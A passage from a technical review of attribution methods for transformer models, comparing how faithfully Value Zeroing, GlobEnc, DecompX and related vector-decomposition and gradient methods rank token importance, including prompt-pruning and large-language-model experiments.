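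In this case, single-word removal badly underestimates the adjectives' importance but still ranks them first, because removing a neutral word would have no effect. The blank-out test compares only rankings, so the underestimate would not affect it. The ranking fails if the model instead has a feature that responds fully to either adjective alone, because removing one adjective then has no effect and both tie with "the".

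Modarressi and colleagues' objection is therefore correct in principle, but it applies only weakly to Mohebbi and colleagues' sentences, in which a single cue word determines the answer. In "The pictures of some hat … scaring Marcus", the model must supply a singular or plural verb. Blanking out "pictures" lowered the correct verb's probability by 0.99, so another word could hardly have substituted for it.

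In sentences like this, the words other than the cue have very small effects, but a rank correlation gives their order as much weight as the position of the cue. This may be one reason why even Value Zeroing's correlation reached only 0.31.

The two papers also used different tasks. Mohebbi and colleagues asked models to fill a gap in a sentence. Modarressi and colleagues used fine-tuned classifiers, and they acknowledge that this difference may have contributed to the disagreement. Sentiment usually depends on several words, some of which oppose the label. Value Zeroing's scores are unsigned, so they don't distinguish opposing words from supporting ones, and the method has the same disadvantage under AOPC as norms do.

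*NormXLogit* also finds Value Zeroing unfaithful on SST-2. That supports Modarressi and colleagues' result for sentiment, but it doesn't overturn the result for grammatical agreement. Settling the dispute would require running both erasure tests on both kinds of task, with the same method of combining layers.

### How far results depend on the training run

Modarressi and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between training runs, so the differences of about 0.03 between propagated norms and GlobEnc might change if someone retrained the classifiers from different starting weights. DecompX's lead of 0.211 on SST-2 is much less likely to disappear.

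Mickus and Vázquez found that the lengths and angles of vectors can vary greatly between training runs, which is a reason to check results across runs. Three of their six models, all translating from Russian to English, differed only in their random starting points. If lengths and angles reflected the task, these three should have developed more similarly during training than models trained on different sets of languages. Tests on the split by source text, target text and biases found no clear evidence of this (p-values between 0.22 and 0.50). When Mickus and Vázquez split the vectors by component instead, six of ten tests found greater similarity at the usual threshold of 0.05.

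They also compared changes in the two measures with changes in translation quality. For the split by source, target and biases, the correlations reached 0.69 over the whole test set but no more than 0.27 for individual sentences. The low sentence-level correlations are a problem for explaining a single translation, although translation quality is only an indirect test of an explanation.

These results are stronger evidence against using lengths and cosines than against decomposition itself. Neither measure uses the model's output layer, and Mickus and Vázquez did not test contributions to a logit. They also treated the whole source text as one part instead of scoring its words separately. Their study is a good reason to repeat DecompX's tests on several training runs, but it doesn't show what those tests would find.

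### Pruning prompts with GlobEnc and DecompX

Raiyan and colleagues used scores from BERT to shorten prompts for five larger models, from Llama-3 8B to OpenAI's o3-mini, and GlobEnc often beat DecompX. GlobEnc did better in nearly all settings at classifying film reviews and answering commonsense questions. DecompX did better on grade-school mathematics problems.

Raiyan and colleagues also tried keeping random tokens and the lowest-ranked tokens. The table gives o3-mini's share of correct answers with half of the tokens kept. With the full prompt, that share was about 0.96 for both tasks.

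| Tokens kept | Reviews, GlobEnc | Reviews, DecompX | Maths, GlobEnc | Maths, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.932 | 0.641 | 0.332 | 0.533 |
| Random | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.058 | 0.011 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.626 | 0.696 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The second column is odd because, for reviews, the tokens that DecompX ranked highest were less useful than those it ranked lowest, and both were much less useful than random tokens. The same order held when Raiyan and colleagues kept 60 or 80 per cent of the tokens.

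A ranking unrelated to the text's meaning should do about as well as random selection. Poor results at both ends suggest that DecompX sorted the words by something other than importance, quite possibly by whether they were positive or negative. Suppose the scores measured support for "positive" in every review. The top half would contain mostly praise and the bottom half mostly criticism. Either half would mislead o3-mini about many reviews, while a random half would keep some of both.

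The experiment didn't test this conjecture. Raiyan and colleagues suggest instead that DecompX's scores for pieces of words help with mathematics but may overwhelm the models on other tasks. In either case, a signed ranking is a poor guide to which words to delete, because it puts a word with a strongly negative score last even though that word may be essential to the meaning of the review.

Their handling of long texts could make this worse. They scored each sentence separately and rescaled DecompX's scores to run from 0 to 1 within that sentence, then ranked all the tokens together. The top word in a neutral sentence of plot summary therefore gets the same score as the top word in the reviewer's verdict. Rescaling also removes the zero point that separates tokens supporting the prediction from tokens opposing it.

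Because the scores come from BERT, the experiment isn't a test of faithfulness, and Raiyan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether the scores predicted the effect of deletions on the larger models. They do derive an upper limit on the harm from deleting a set $D$ of $q$ tokens with scores $s_i$:

$$f(D)\le C\sum_{i\in D}s_i+\frac{\gamma}{2}\,q(q-1)$$

Here $f$ measures the increase in the model's error, and $\gamma$ is the largest interaction between any two tokens. The limit assumes that deleting token $i$ alone raises the error by at most $C s_i$. Because rescaling gives the lowest-scoring token in each sentence a score of 0, the assumption implies that deleting that token does not raise the error, even if it is the word "not".

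Raiyan and colleagues describe redundant tokens as a harmless case, in which deleting two together may have less effect than the sum of deleting each alone. But redundancy can also do the opposite and make $\gamma$ large. For example, "great" and "amusing" can each be safe to delete while the other remains, but deleting both can reverse the prediction.

### Comparisons on large language models

DecompX's own tests cover only BERT and RoBERTa, and memory and running time make larger comparisons difficult. One of *NormXLogit*'s comparison tables has DecompX results in only three of nine columns. In a separate timing test on BERT, DecompX's running time rose noticeably with input length, while simple gradient methods took almost the same time at every length.

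Hong and colleagues compared their own propagation method, DePass, with three gradient methods and three attention methods, including rollout. They ran the comparison on Llama-2-13B, using factual prompts and sentences about a gift. Masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest changed the correct answer's probability much more than masking those chosen by the other methods. When they kept only the highest-ranked tokens, all the methods performed similarly, with attention methods slightly ahead.

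This result extends the case for vector propagation to a much larger model, but the comparison did not include DecompX or ALTI-Logit. Hong and colleagues also measured the size of the change without its direction:

$$\left|\frac{p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid\tilde x)}{p(\hat y\mid x)}\right|$$

On this measure, a fall in probability from 0.4 to 0.2 and a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 both score 0.5. A method can therefore score higher for giving a top rank to a word that opposed the answer, whereas the same ranking would lower its AOPC score. The scores from the two tests aren't comparable, even though both papers describe them as measures of faithfulness.

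Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to Llama models and compared it with layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP. The comparison is relevant because relevance propagation is similar to DecompX, but the test uses subject–verb agreement, so it again measures plausibility.

Longer answers add another difficulty because a generative model makes a new prediction for every token it writes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that attribution methods can produce very different distributions of scores from one step to the next. This matters if a test keeps each token in proportion to its score. Such a test would keep most of the text for a method that gives every token 0.9, but almost none for a method that gives one token 1 and the rest 0. The first method could then appear to find sufficient evidence only because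 the test removed so little text.

The paper that introduces Grad-ELLM, a method that combines gradients with attention, controls how much information remains, much as Modarressi and colleagues do by masking a fixed share of tokens. Its tests distinguish methods that find a small set of tokens sufficient for the prediction from methods that find a broad set whose removal damages it. Some methods give high scores to many tokens and so select little. The paper's results for Grad-ELLM still need an independent check because it is evaluating its own method.
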